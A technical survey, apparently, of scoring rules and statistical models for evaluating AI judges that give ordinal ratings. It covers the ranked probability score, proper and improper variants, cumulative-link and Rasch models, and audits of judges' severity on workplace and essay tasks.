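On a five-step scale where people give the ratings with frequencies 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, a judge that always forecasts these base rates has an ECE of 0. Its RPS is not 0. The cumulative frequencies are 0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.75, and since the forecast has no resolution and no miscalibration, only the uncertainty remains:

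(0.0475 + 0.1275 + 0.2275 + 0.1875) / 4 = 0.1475

A judge needs an average score below 0.1475 on these responses to show that it is worth running. Always predicting the most common rating with certainty scores 0.20, which is worse than the constant forecast.

The benchmark changes with the data. If 90% of the ratings were 4 and the rest were evenly split between 3 and 5, the constant forecast would score 0.024. An RPS of 0.10 would be respectable on the first set and terrible on the second. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores from different sets of cases because some sets are easier to predict than others.

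One remedy is a skill score, 1 − RPS/RPS_ref, where RPS_ref is the score of the constant forecast on the same responses. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one no better than the base rates, and negative for a worse one. The judge with forecasts A and B has a skill of only 0.018. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. But Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier score, the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows, so the problem mainly affects very small test sets.

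Forecasts from repeated sampling need a correction too. Constantinou and Fenton mention a bias in the RPS that is strongest for small samples, and its size is easy to derive. If the judge's underlying probabilities are exactly right, the noise in m draws adds Fₖ(1 − Fₖ)/m to the expected squared gap at each boundary. With ten draws, the RPS is 10% too high on average, so a sampled judge scores worse than an equally good one whose token probabilities are available. Subtracting F̂ₖ(1 − F̂ₖ)/(m − 1) from each squared gap, where F̂ₖ is the share of draws at or below k, removes the bias.

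### Should distance count?

The best-known argument over distance is about football. Constantinou and Fenton argued in 2012 that a home win, a draw and an away win form an ordered scale, because a team that trails by one goal needs one more for a draw and two more for a win. In a lottery, by contrast, if the winning number is 10, a guess of 9 is no closer than a guess of 49. They reviewed the scoring rules used in earlier studies of football forecasts and tested them on five invented matches, each with two competing forecasts and a result.

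The argument depends mainly on two of the matches, both home wins. In match 4, the forecasts for home win, draw and away win are 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, 0.10, 0.30. Their log and Brier scores are equal, but the first forecast, which gives the draw a higher probability, has the lower and therefore better RPS, 0.085 against 0.125. In match 5, the forecasts are 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.55, 0.10, 0.35. The second, which gives the home win a higher probability, has better log and Brier scores, but the first has the better RPS, 0.126 against 0.163. Constantinou and Fenton admit that this match is controversial, but they defend the RPS with the example of a gambler who bets that the away team will not win. The risk of losing that bet is 5% under the first forecast and 35% under the second.

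Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that one result cannot show which forecast was better. Even in match 1, where one forecast gives a home win probability 1 and the other gives it 0.9, the second is better if the true probability is 0.9. He also objects to rewarding probability placed on results that did not happen. If a home win were certain in match 5, the RPS would still score the forecast with the lower home-win probability as better. For the gambler, he suggests adding up the probabilities of the results that win the bet and scoring the total on its own as a yes-or-no forecast.

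He prefers the log score, which he calls the ignorance score. It is the only proper rule that is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the observed outcome. With logarithms to base 2, a lead of one bit means that one forecaster gave the outcomes twice as much probability as the other, on geometric average.

Wheatcroft supported this with two simulations. Both compared a perfect forecaster, who always reported the true probabilities, with an imperfect one, and counted how often the perfect forecaster got the better score after n matches under each scoring rule. The first used the forecast pairs from the five matches. The log score did best overall, and in match 4 the RPS did clearly worse than the log and Brier scores and improved little with more data. The second used realistic probabilities drawn from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 matches. When the two forecasters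 were very similar, the log score did best, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. When they differed more, the log score still tended to do best, but there was generally no significant difference between the other two.

This is good evidence that the log score uses data efficiently, although the result was almost guaranteed. The forecaster with the better total log score is the one who gave the observed results a higher probability. If exactly one of two forecasters is right, and each is equally likely to be, no other rule picks the right one more often (ties aside). But every real judge is imperfect, so the choice of score depends on which errors matter more. Proper scores can rank imperfect judges differently no matter how much data there is, and Wheatcroft largely leaves this issue to future work.

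The log score and the RPS can rank two judges differently. Suppose people rate a set of responses 4 for harm. Judge X puts 0.35 on rating 4 and 0.65 on rating 3, while judge Y puts 0.40 on rating 4 and 0.60 on rating 1. Y has the better log score (0.92 against 1.05), and X has the better RPS (0.11 against 0.27). If the pipeline sends responses rated 3 or more for review, X is much more useful, because it gives a probability of 1 that these responses need review and Y gives only 0.40. If the threshold is 4, Y is slightly better.

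A 1989 theorem by Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery discuss, extends this into a general rationale for the RPS. Consider an operator who blocks a response when its forecast risk exceeds a threshold c. Her loss is c if she blocks a response needlessly and 1 − c if she lets a harmful one through, so c reflects how much she minds each kind of error. The binary Brier score is twice her average loss over c from 0 to 1. The RPS is therefore twice the average loss to operators whose action levels are spread evenly over the boundaries and whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecast that is three steps off misleads operators at three action levels, so it should score worse than one that is a single step off.

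The RPS suits a judge whose forecasts serve several purposes or undecided ones. When there is one known action level, Wheatcroft's advice to the gambler applies, and the Brier score at that boundary is more informative than the RPS or the log score. The log score is still better for detecting small differences from little data, and it is a common training loss.

A logarithmic score can also take distance into account. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation of the software package scoringrules, defines a ranked logarithmic score, which adds up a log score for each boundary instead of a Brier score. It is strictly proper by the same argument as the RPS. The near forecast scores 1.204 and the far forecast 3.612, again a ratio of three. However, the score is infinite if even one boundary probability of 0 or 1 turns out wrong.

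### Unequal steps and boundary weights

The RPS measures distance by counting the boundaries between ratings, so it penalizes a miss from 1 to 2 as much as a miss from 4 to 5. Haas and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, an ordinal scale has no natural notion of distance, and numbering the labels from 1 to K is only a common practice. On HelpSteer2's helpfulness scale, for example, the drop from 3 to 2 is arguably bigger than the drop from 4 to 3.

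Equal steps are not needed for the proof, however. If they are the wrong assumption, the true probabilities still have the best expected score, and only the ranking of imperfect forecasts suffers. An analyst who knows that some steps are larger can weight the boundaries:

weighted RPS = Σₖ wₖ(Fₖ − Oₖ)² / Σₖ wₖ

The weight wₖ acts as the length of the step from k to k+1. As long as every weight is positive, the score is strictly proper, because an honest forecast still minimises the expected value of each term. If the boundary between 3 and 4 has weight 5 and the other three have weight 1, the near forecast scores 0.31 and the far forecast 0.43. The far forecast is 1.4 times as bad as the near one, instead of three times, because both make the same mistake at the boundary with the largest weight.

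Giving a boundary a weight of zero weakens the guarantee. If the boundary between 1 and 2 has zero weight, a judge can split its probability between those two ratings in any way without changing its score.

The weights must also not depend on the rating that people give. Doubling the penalty when a judge underestimates harm, for example, rewards it for overstating the risk. If the true probability of a harmful rating is 0.3 and the penalty is doubled when people give that rating, the judge gets its best expected score by reporting 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7) = 0.46. An operator who worries more about underestimates should use weights that reward accurate probabilities and block at a lower threshold. The choice of weights for harm depends on what the pipeline does with the scores.

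### A variant that rewards overconfidence

Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, applied the RPS to medical image grading, where he found no earlier use of it. He objected that its penalty for a confident miss grows only in proportion to the distance, while graders of disease usually want it to grow with the square of the distance. He also objected that the RPS implicitly favors symmetric forecasts. When the middle of three classes is correct, the forecast 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 gets a better score (0.09) than the forecast 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 (0.1025), although the second puts more probability on the correct class.

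Wheatcroft's point about single results answers the second objection. If 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 are the true probabilities, the lopsided forecast's RPS is better by 0.0425 per case on average. That forecast scores worse when the middle class occurs because it gave a high probability to the lowest class, which did not occur.

Galdran's remedy, the squared absolute RPS, adds up the absolute gaps instead of the squared ones and then squares the total. In his worked example, he averages the gaps over the boundaries before squaring, so the symmetric forecast still scores 0.09 and the lopsided one drops to 0.0625.

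Galdran tested four scores on two sets of images: heart ultrasound scans with three grades of aortic stenosis, and retinal photographs with five grades of diabetic eye disease. A neural network graded each test image. For each score, he ranked the network's forecasts, gradually removed the worst ones, and measured how well the most probable grades of the remaining images agreed with the correct grades. Agreement should improve fastest with the score that best identifies bad forecasts. He summarised the change in agreement by the area under its curve, using quadratic weighted kappa (higher is better) and expected cost (lower is better).

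| Score used for sorting | Heart, kappa | Heart, cost | Retina, kappa | Retina, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 13.46 | 3.76 | 17.36 | 2.84 |
| Log | 13.56 | 3.62 | 17.44 | 2.67 |
| RPS | 14.76 | 2.68 | 17.81 | 1.99 |
| Squared absolute RPS | 14.95 | 2.53 | 17.86 | 1.88 |

The scores that take distance into account did better on every measure, but the measures do so too. Removing the farthest misses first is almost certain to improve a measure that penalises far misses most. The experiment shows that the RPS is good at finding large ordinal errors, which is useful for error analysis. It provides little evidence about whether a score favours accurate probabilities, because the measures depend only on the most probable grade.

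The variant that came out on top is in fact improper. Its absolute gaps add up to E|X − y|, the average distance between forecast and outcome, so it has lost the term that credits a forecast for admitting uncertainty. With true probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the expected scores are:

| Forecast | Squared absolute RPS | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.186 | 0.210 |
| Certain: 0, 1, 0 | 0.150 | 0.300 |

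Under the variant, the honest forecast receives a penalty of 0.25 if the outcome is at either end and 0.09 if it is in the middle, for an average of 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.186. A forecast that is certain of the middle rating receives a penalty of 0.25 at either end and none in the middle, for an average of 0.150. Because the second average is lower, a developer who tuned a judge on this score would push it towards false confidence.

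There is a proper way to penalise far misses more steeply. Gneiting and Raftery describe the energy score, which in its negative form raises both distances in the second formula for the RPS to a power β:

E|X − y|^β − ½ E|X − X′|^β

The energy score is strictly proper for any β between 0 and 2, and β = 1 gives the RPS multiplied by K−1. With β = 1.5, the far forecast scores 5.2 times as badly as the near one. At β = 2, the score reduces to the squared distance between the human's rating and the forecast's average, so it is proper but not strictly proper. For example, a forecast split evenly between 1 and 5 scores the same as one that is certain of 3.

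### Exact match, absolute error and kappa

Most evaluations of AI judges report measures of agreement between single ratings, none of which test confidence.

Exact match is the share of responses for which the judge's most probable rating equals the human's. Gneiting and Raftery call it the zero-one score and class it as proper but not strictly proper. If the true probabilities of three ratings are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, a judge that reports those probabilities and a judge that assigns probability 1 to the middle rating both match 40% of the time.

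Mean absolute error is the average number of steps between the judge's rating and the human's. The best single rating to report is the median of the true distribution, and the measure does not reflect how sure the judge was. It can be extended to whole forecasts by averaging the distance over the forecast's probabilities, but the resulting score is improper. In the same example, reporting the true distribution gives an expected error of 0.84 steps, while putting all the probability on the middle rating gives only 0.6.

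Squared error on the expected rating depends on the forecast probabilities only through the mean rating. It is the energy score at β = 2, so it gives the same score to a forecast that people will either love or hate a response and a forecast that everyone will find it mediocre, if both have the same mean.

Quadratic weighted kappa compares the squared differences between judge and human ratings with those that chance would produce:

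κ = 1 − (mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference after pairing the ratings at random)

Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Like exact match, it is the same for two judges that give the same ratings, even if one is 40% sure of each rating and the other is 100% sure. It can also be higher for a judge with larger errors. Suppose a judge's ratings are its best estimates of the average human rating, which can be fractions, and they explain a quarter of the variance in human ratings. Its kappa is 0.40. If it doubles every estimate's distance from the overall average, its mean squared error rises by a third, but its kappa rises to 0.50, because kappa is highest when the judge's ratings vary as much as the human ones.

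## Cumulative-link models and the assumptions behind them

A cumulative-link model produces forecasts by turning one number per response, the hidden score, into a probability for every rating. Either ECE or the RPS can then evaluate those forecasts. Because the model builds in the order of the ratings, developers can train it with the ordinary log score. But the model relies on a strong assumption about how raters disagree.

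### From a hidden score to a forecast

Several statisticians derived the model in the 1960s and 1970s, but *Order Matters* notes that most of the credit usually goes to McCullagh (1980), in *Regression Models for Ordinal Data*. Imagine each rater's opinion of a response as a point on a continuous line. Opinions scatter around the response's hidden score s, and ordered cut-points c₁ < … < c_{K−1} divide the line into ratings. The forecast probability of a rating of at most k is then

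Fₖ = F(cₖ − s)

The function F describes the scatter. With the logit link it is the logistic function σ, and with the probit link it is the cumulative normal curve. The probability of exactly k is again Fₖ − Fₖ₋₁. For a response with a hidden score of 1.0 and cut-points at −2, −0.5, 0.8 and 2.2, the logit link gives:

| Rating | cₖ − s | At most this rating | Exactly this rating |
|---|---|---|---|
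| 1 | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| 5 | | 1 | 0.23 |

The mean rating is 3.55. The choice of link matters little. The logistic curve is wider than the standard normal curve, but if we divide the distances by 1.7 to compensate, the probit link gives probabilities of 0.04, 0.15, 0.26, 0.31 and 0.24.

McCullagh called the logit version the proportional odds model. Raising the hidden score by 1 multiplies the odds of exceeding each boundary by e ≈ 2.72. If the response's score rises from 1.0 to 2.0, the odds of a rating above 3 go from 1.22 to 3.32, and the odds of a rating above 4 go from 0.30 to 0.82. The model therefore assumes that any improvement to a response multiplies its odds of avoiding the worst rating and its odds of getting the best one by the same factor.

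The hidden scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to the score and to every cut-point leaves the forecast unchanged, and so does doubling the score, the cut-points and the width of the scatter. *Clustering Longitudinal Ordinal Data via Finite Mixture of Matrix-Variate Distributions* (2024) therefore recommends fixing some of these quantities before estimating the rest, and many programs set the first cut-point to 0. The missing unit also limits what ratings can reveal about shared mistakes. According to *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026), if a judge and its reference raters all use ordinal scales, no number of reference raters is enough to work out how strongly their errors correlate with the judge's, because each new rater brings another unknown scale. (Assuming that all reference raters are equally reliable solves the problem,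 but ordinal ratings cannot test that assumption.)

### Fitting by likelihood

Maximum likelihood finds the hidden scores and cut-points that make the observed ratings most probable, which is the same as minimising the total log score. In a reward model, a neural network computes the hidden score from the prompt and response, and training adjusts the network and the cut-points together.

The log score ignores the distance between ratings, but it can still train an ordinal model because the model itself encodes their order. An ordinary classifier can move probability from rating 4 to rating 1 without affecting ratings 2 and 3, but a cumulative-link model can only lower the hidden score, which shifts probability down the scale through the ratings in between. The model in the example has a log score of 1.14 if the human gives a 4, 1.32 for a 3, 2.00 for a 2 and 3.05 for a 1. The penalty grows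 with distance because the model gave the distant ratings less probability.

### The all-threshold loss

Rennie and Srebro, in *Loss Functions for Preference Levels*, proposed a different way to train the same kind of score. Their all-threshold loss sums a penalty for every cut-point, and the penalty is larger if the hidden score is on the wrong side. They argued for it partly on computational grounds, remarking that with ordered logit and probit models, "even just evaluating the likelihood of a predictor is not straight-forward" (quoted by Afsharrad and colleagues).

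Afsharrad and colleagues present the all-threshold loss as an approach that assumes no probability model, but with a logistic penalty it scores the logit model's probabilities. The penalty at boundary k is −ln Fₖ if the human's rating is at most k and −ln(1 − Fₖ) otherwise, where Fₖ = σ(cₖ − s) is the logit model's probability that the rating is at most k. The loss is therefore a sum of binary log scores over the boundaries, which is the ranked logarithmic score from the previous section, so the distance between ratings counts in the score as well as in the model.

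The difference from likelihood is easiest to see in how hard each human rating pushes the hidden score up or down during training. For the response in the example:

| Human rating | Log score | All-threshold loss | Push from log score | Push from all-threshold loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.05 | 5.81 | −0.95 | −2.55 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.81 | −0.77 | −1.55 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 1.31 | −0.37 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 1.11 | +0.22 | +0.45 |
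| 5 | 1.46 | 2.31 | +0.77 | +1.45 |

The push is the amount by which the loss falls per unit increase in the hidden score. For the all-threshold loss, each boundary contributes Fₖ − Oₖ, and the sum is the human's rating minus the expected rating (for example, 4 − 3.55 = 0.45). If several people rate one response and training can freely adjust its hidden score, training stops when the expected rating equals the average of their ratings.

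When the human gives rating k, the gradient of the log score with respect to the latent score is Fₖ + Fₖ₋₁ − 1, and its size never exceeds 1. A careless rater who gives a 1 to an excellent response therefore distorts the fit less under the log score than under the all-threshold loss. If large misses are genuine and matter a lot, the larger gradient of the all-threshold loss is an advantage.

If two adjacent cut-points were out of order, the model would give the rating between them a negative probability. *Remarks on Loss Function of Threshold Method for Ordinal Regression Problem* (Yamasaki and Tanaka, 2024) proves that for many common all-threshold losses, including the logistic one, the best-fitting cut-points are in order even without a constraint.

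### Consensus and polarisation get the same forecast

Suppose everyone gives response A a 3, while half the raters give response B a 1 and the other half give it a 5. With the same cut-points as before, the likelihood is highest when A has a hidden score of 0.15 and B has a hidden score of 0.10:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast for A | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
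| Human ratings of B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Forecast for B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The two forecasts are almost identical, and the rating forecast as most likely for B is one that nobody gave. To fit B's ratings, the model would have to raise the probability of "at most 2" and lower the probability of "at most 3" relative to its forecast for A. But changing the hidden score moves the probabilities at all boundaries in the same direction. The all-threshold loss doesn't help, because both responses have an average rating of 3.

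Refitting the cut-points doesn't help either. If a data set contained equal numbers of responses like A and B, refitting would give all of them the forecast 0.25, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.25. This is the constant forecast from the earlier sections, which is calibrated but wrong about every response.

Yamasaki and Tanaka found that threshold methods may classify poorly when the ratings of individual items tend to have more than one peak, but they also cite earlier work in which many standard ordinal data sets were almost entirely single-peaked. Olsson (2022), in *Power Properties of Ordinal Regression Models for Likert Type Data*, writes that such data rarely have more than one peak in his experience. Differences in spread are probably a more common problem. For example, raters may agree closely about a factual answer but disagree widely about a poem with the same average rating.

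### Giving the model more freedom

The most direct remedy gives each response its own spread d:

Fₖ = F((cₖ − s) / d)

With a hidden score of 0.1 and a spread of 0.25, the forecast becomes 0.00, 0.08, 0.86, 0.06, 0.00, which is close to the consensus on A. A spread of 4 gives 0.37, 0.09, 0.08, 0.08, 0.37. This forecast has two peaks because the intervals for ratings 1 and 5 extend to infinity and collect all the extreme opinions. A reward model can compute the spread as a second output. Estimating it separately for each response takes many ratings, and data sets like HelpSteer2 have only a few per response.

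However, a larger spread cannot describe raters who split between 2 and 4, because the interval for 3 lies between the intervals for those ratings. Describing them requires a mixture of two groups with different hidden scores. If half the raters have opinions centred on −1.25 and the other half on 1.5, each with a spread of 0.4, the forecast for ratings 1 to 5 is 0.07, 0.37, 0.13, 0.35, 0.07. Fitting the mixture requires even more data, because it involves estimating two scores, their spreads and the size of each group.

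Partial proportional odds models let a feature of the response have a different effect at each boundary between ratings. A small factual error might make a 5 less likely without making a 1 more likely. However, the boundary probabilities can cross. In the first example, the probabilities of "at most 2" and "at most 3" are 0.18 and 0.45. If a feature raises the first to 0.50 and leaves the second unchanged, rating 3 has a probability of −0.05. Christensen's *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal* describes software that fits models with partial proportional odds, varying spreads and other link functions.

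### Raters with different standards

Some apparent disagreement comes from raters who share an opinion but place the cut-points differently. If one rater's cut-points are all 1 higher than in the example, her mean rating for the response with a hidden score of 1.0 is 2.91 instead of 3.55. The forecast for a pool of strict and lenient raters is wider than the forecast for any one of them.

Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, estimate such differences. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write the model as

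ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the hidden score of the item, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the rater's severity and τₖ is a threshold. The formula compares neighbouring ratings, while a cumulative-link model compares all ratings up to k with all ratings above k. *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019) classes the two as different families, but papers on AI judges do not always distinguish them. For example, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) places its thresholds on a "cumulative logit scale", although its formula compares neighbouring ratings.

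A severity parameter shifts all of a rater's thresholds by the same amount. It can correct for a strict judge but not for one that avoids 1 and 5, which needs its own set of thresholds. The Bridge model of Maia Polo and colleagues, a cumulative model, goes partway by using one set of thresholds for humans and another for the AI judge.

The Rasch threshold τₖ is the point where ratings k−1 and k are equally likely, after subtracting severity and difficulty. Unlike cumulative cut-points, these thresholds can be out of order without producing negative probabilities. If τ₃ is above τ₄, 3 is not the most likely rating at any hidden score. Sachdeva and Boudol found many such reversals when nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments. The thresholds for sentiment and respect were in order, but those for dehumanisation,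 violence and genocide had no general order. The models still agreed well with each other on violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement), so high agreement between judges is not evidence that they use every step of a scale.

Researchers can also use Rasch models to test whether AI judges' ratings predict how widely people will disagree. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to the ratings of eight people and another to those of 17 small open-weight AI judges. Both groups had rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For each summary and quality, the researchers then computed the average distance between the actual ratings and the model's expected ratings.

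The human and AI estimates of overall quality had a correlation of 0.37, but the leftover distances had a correlation of 0.15. Between three expert raters and the seven largest judges, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality but 0.09 for the distances. Cong and colleagues point out that a large distance can also mean that the model fits badly, so it is not a pure measure of disagreement. Even so, the result is a reason not to use disagreement among AI judges as the spread in a forecast of human ratings. The largest judge had only 14 billion parameters, and stronger models might do better.

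### Treating ratings as numbers

Many researchers skip ordinal models and average the ratings as if the steps were equal. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, and every article that analysed ordinal data (68 in total, according to the lecture slides *Ordinal Models*) did this. They showed that the practice can lead researchers to find differences that don't exist, miss real ones or get their direction wrong. Averaging several ordinal measures does not remove the problem.

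The reversals happen when groups differ in spread. Suppose opinions of chatbot P centre on 2.0 with a spread of 1, while opinions of chatbot Q centre on 2.5 with a spread of 3. The usual cut-points give:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 4.12 |
| Q | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 3.71 |

Q has the higher hidden score but the lower mean rating, because its very favourable opinions are capped at 5 while its unfavourable ones lower the average. Collecting more ratings would only make the reversal more certain.

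The choice of method matters much less when spreads are equal. Olsson simulated 1,000 pairs of samples for each of several conditions, using hidden distributions with the same spread. An ordered probit model detected differences more often than a t test on the raw numbers, but the advantage was small with 30 ratings per group. The test also favoured the probit model, because Olsson used that model to generate the data. In *Development of the SWB-HL*, a 173-person study of a well-being questionnaire, the item means from the two methods correlated at 0.92 across 18 items.

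A more basic objection is that the hidden scale is also an assumption. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) argues this for factor analysis, a method for finding common causes behind many survey questions. Simulations that favour ordinal models usually start from normally distributed hidden opinions, and one could just as easily design a simulation in which the ordinal model is the biased one. Equal steps between ratings are implausible, but so are step sizes based only on how often people use each rating. This is a fair criticism of the claim that Q is "really" better than P, because that claim holds only if the hidden scale measures what we care about.

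Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, come closest to a direct reply to Liddell and Kruschke. They argue that researchers should first check whether one distribution is higher than the other at every boundary, a condition called stochastic dominance. If it isn't, no comparison of averages is meaningful, whether it uses raw numbers, ranks or hidden scores. P and Q fail this test because P is more likely to get at least a 4 (0.77 against 0.64), but Q is more likely to get a 5. An operator with a known action level can compare the probabilities at that boundary without assuming equal steps or a hidden scale.

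### Checking a fitted model

The same idea gives a simple check of the proportional odds assumption. Take two groups of responses, such as short and long ones, and compute the log-odds of a rating of at most k in each group. If the groups differ only in their hidden score, the difference in log-odds is the same at every boundary. Schnuerch and colleagues invented two data sets in which 100 marines and 100 students say how often they feel sad, on a five-step scale. The differences between the groups' log-odds are:

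| Boundary | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0.54 | 2.54 |
| 2 or less | 0.61 | 1.79 |
| 3 or less | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 4 or less | 0.81 | −0.54 |

A single shift describes the first data set reasonably well. In the second, 40% of the marines answer "never" and 30% answer "always", so the difference changes sign and no shift can fit. Schnuerch and colleagues use a probit scale and formally compare four Bayesian models: no difference, a constant shift, dominance without a constant shift, and no restriction.

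Forecasts for single responses need a further check on ratings that played no part in the fitting. At each boundary, an analyst can fit the line

log-odds of (Y ≤ k) = aₖ + bₖ × log-odds of Fₖ

A calibrated model has aₖ = 0 and bₖ = 1 at every boundary. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts at that boundary are too extreme. The pattern across boundaries often suggests a remedy. If every aₖ is off in the same direction for one rater, the cause is probably that rater's severity. Failure at a single boundary suggests that a feature's effect differs across boundaries. If the model gives too little probability to both ends of the scale for creative prompts but too much for factual ones, it needs a spread that varies with the prompt. This error can cancel out when the analyst pools all prompts, so it helps to repeat the check for each prompt type. The outermost boundaries usually need the most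 data, because few ratings fall beyond them.

A good likelihood cannot replace these checks, because the log score depends on how informative the forecasts are as well as how calibrated they are. Suppose a model forecasts a probability of 0.95 of crossing a boundary for half the responses and 0.05 for the rest, while the true frequencies are 0.85 and 0.15. Its log score at that boundary is 0.49, much better than the 0.69 of a calibrated constant forecast of 0.5 (lower is better). Maximum likelihood also finds only the best member of the chosen family, as the identical forecasts for A and B showed. Maia Polo and colleagues accordingly expect calibrated forecasts from their model only if it is "reasonably well-specified".

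The likelihood on the training data can be misleading. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a reward model can place every training example between the correct cut-points, then neither likelihood nor the all-threshold loss has a finite best solution unless developers add a penalty for large parameters. For example, a response that people rated 4 might have a hidden score of 1.5, midway between the cut-points at 0.8 and 2.2. The model gives rating 4 a probability of 0.34. Doubling the score and all the cut-points raises this to 0.60, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.998. The training likelihood improves each time, although the model has learned nothing new about the response. A large network that can memorise its training ratings will therefore become more certain as it trains, and its final confidence will depend on the penalty and on when training stops, not on how much people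 disagree.

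## Audits of how AI judges use rating scales

An off-the-shelf AI judge is not fitted to the cut-points that people use between ratings, and pipelines usually take its scores without adjustment. Audits compare these unadjusted scores with human ratings. Their terms come from research on exam marking, where severity means tending to mark lower than other raters, central tendency means avoiding the ends of the scale, and halo means letting an overall impression influence the marks for separate qualities.

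### Severity and acceptance rates

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* examines how severely AI judges score responses to workplace tasks. People with experience in the relevant occupation had rated AI-written responses from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means the response is usable without edits. The audit compares 4,501 of these ratings with scores from 33 judge configurations, which combine six model families with different prompts and, in some cases, fine-tuning.

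Most configurations were similarly good at ranking. When workers gave two responses to a task different ratings, the median configuration put them in the same order 63% of the time (ties count as half), and the best did so 66% of the time. The median configuration was only about as accurate as a regression on the words in the response, fitted to other workers' ratings, which scored 64%. Acceptance rates, meaning the share of responses rated 7 or higher, varied much more. Workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 3.0% and Llama 3.3 70B, which gave nearly everything the same score, accepted 97.9%. Opus 4.7 averaged 3.23 points below the workers and one fine-tuned judge averaged about 1.2 points above them, yet their ranking accuracy was almost identical (59.5% and 59.6%).

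Checking the average difference is not enough either. GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 0.12 points above the workers, the smallest gap of any judge, but it accepted 78.4% of the responses because its scores bunched up near the threshold. The researchers also picked a judge using half of the tasks and measured its acceptance-rate error on the other half. The average error was 10.5 percentage points when they picked by ranking accuracy and 17.3 when they picked by the smallest average difference. Picking by the acceptance rate itself reduced the error to 5.8 and lowered ranking accuracy by only 0.018.

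Correcting a judge's average score does not necessarily correct its estimate of the acceptance rate, the share of responses rated 7 or higher. The researchers refitted each judge's scores to predict the average worker rating, which reduced the average difference to 0.003 points or less. The share of corrected scores at 7 or higher was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points, because predictions of an average vary less than the ratings themselves. For example, if each of 100 responses has a 60% chance of a 7 or higher and an expected rating of 6.6, every corrected score is 6.6, so the count is 0 instead of the expected 60. Adding up calibrated probabilities of a rating of 7 or higher gives the right total, but the constant forecast does this equally well.

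Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found similar differences in severity among essay markers. Twelve judges each marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 that adds up five separate marks. Their averages spread over 219 points, but all twelve had correlations with the human marks between 0.47 and 0.56. Five of them show how little the usual statistics reveal:

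| Judge | Average difference from human marks | Correlation | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Qwen3's average is 134 points closer to the human average than Sonnet 4.6's, but its kappa is slightly lower because kappa depends on ranking, spread and offset together. A low kappa is a reason to look for an offset, but only the average signed difference gives the offset's size and direction. Correlation and ranking accuracy cannot detect a constant offset, however large the sample.

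Sunkavalli compared the judges with two trained raters on 1,400 English essays. The raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the gap between the highest and lowest averages among eleven judges was 15% to 33%. A wider gap is expected with eleven judges than with two raters, but the standard deviation of the judges' averages was also 8 to 15 times as large. However, the raters were trained in the marking scheme and the judges saw only a condensed guide, so untrained people might have been a fairer comparison.

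Sunkavalli set the hypotheses before collecting data and reports the ones that failed. The evidence for that timing is the author's own records, because the public copy dates from afterwards. One failed hypothesis was that correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with people. The correction reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but every reversal was small enough to be due to chance.

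### Compression towards the middle

In the clock drawing test, patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and clinicians score it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can indicate cognitive impairment. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 drawings from a US study of older people, about 100 for each human score.

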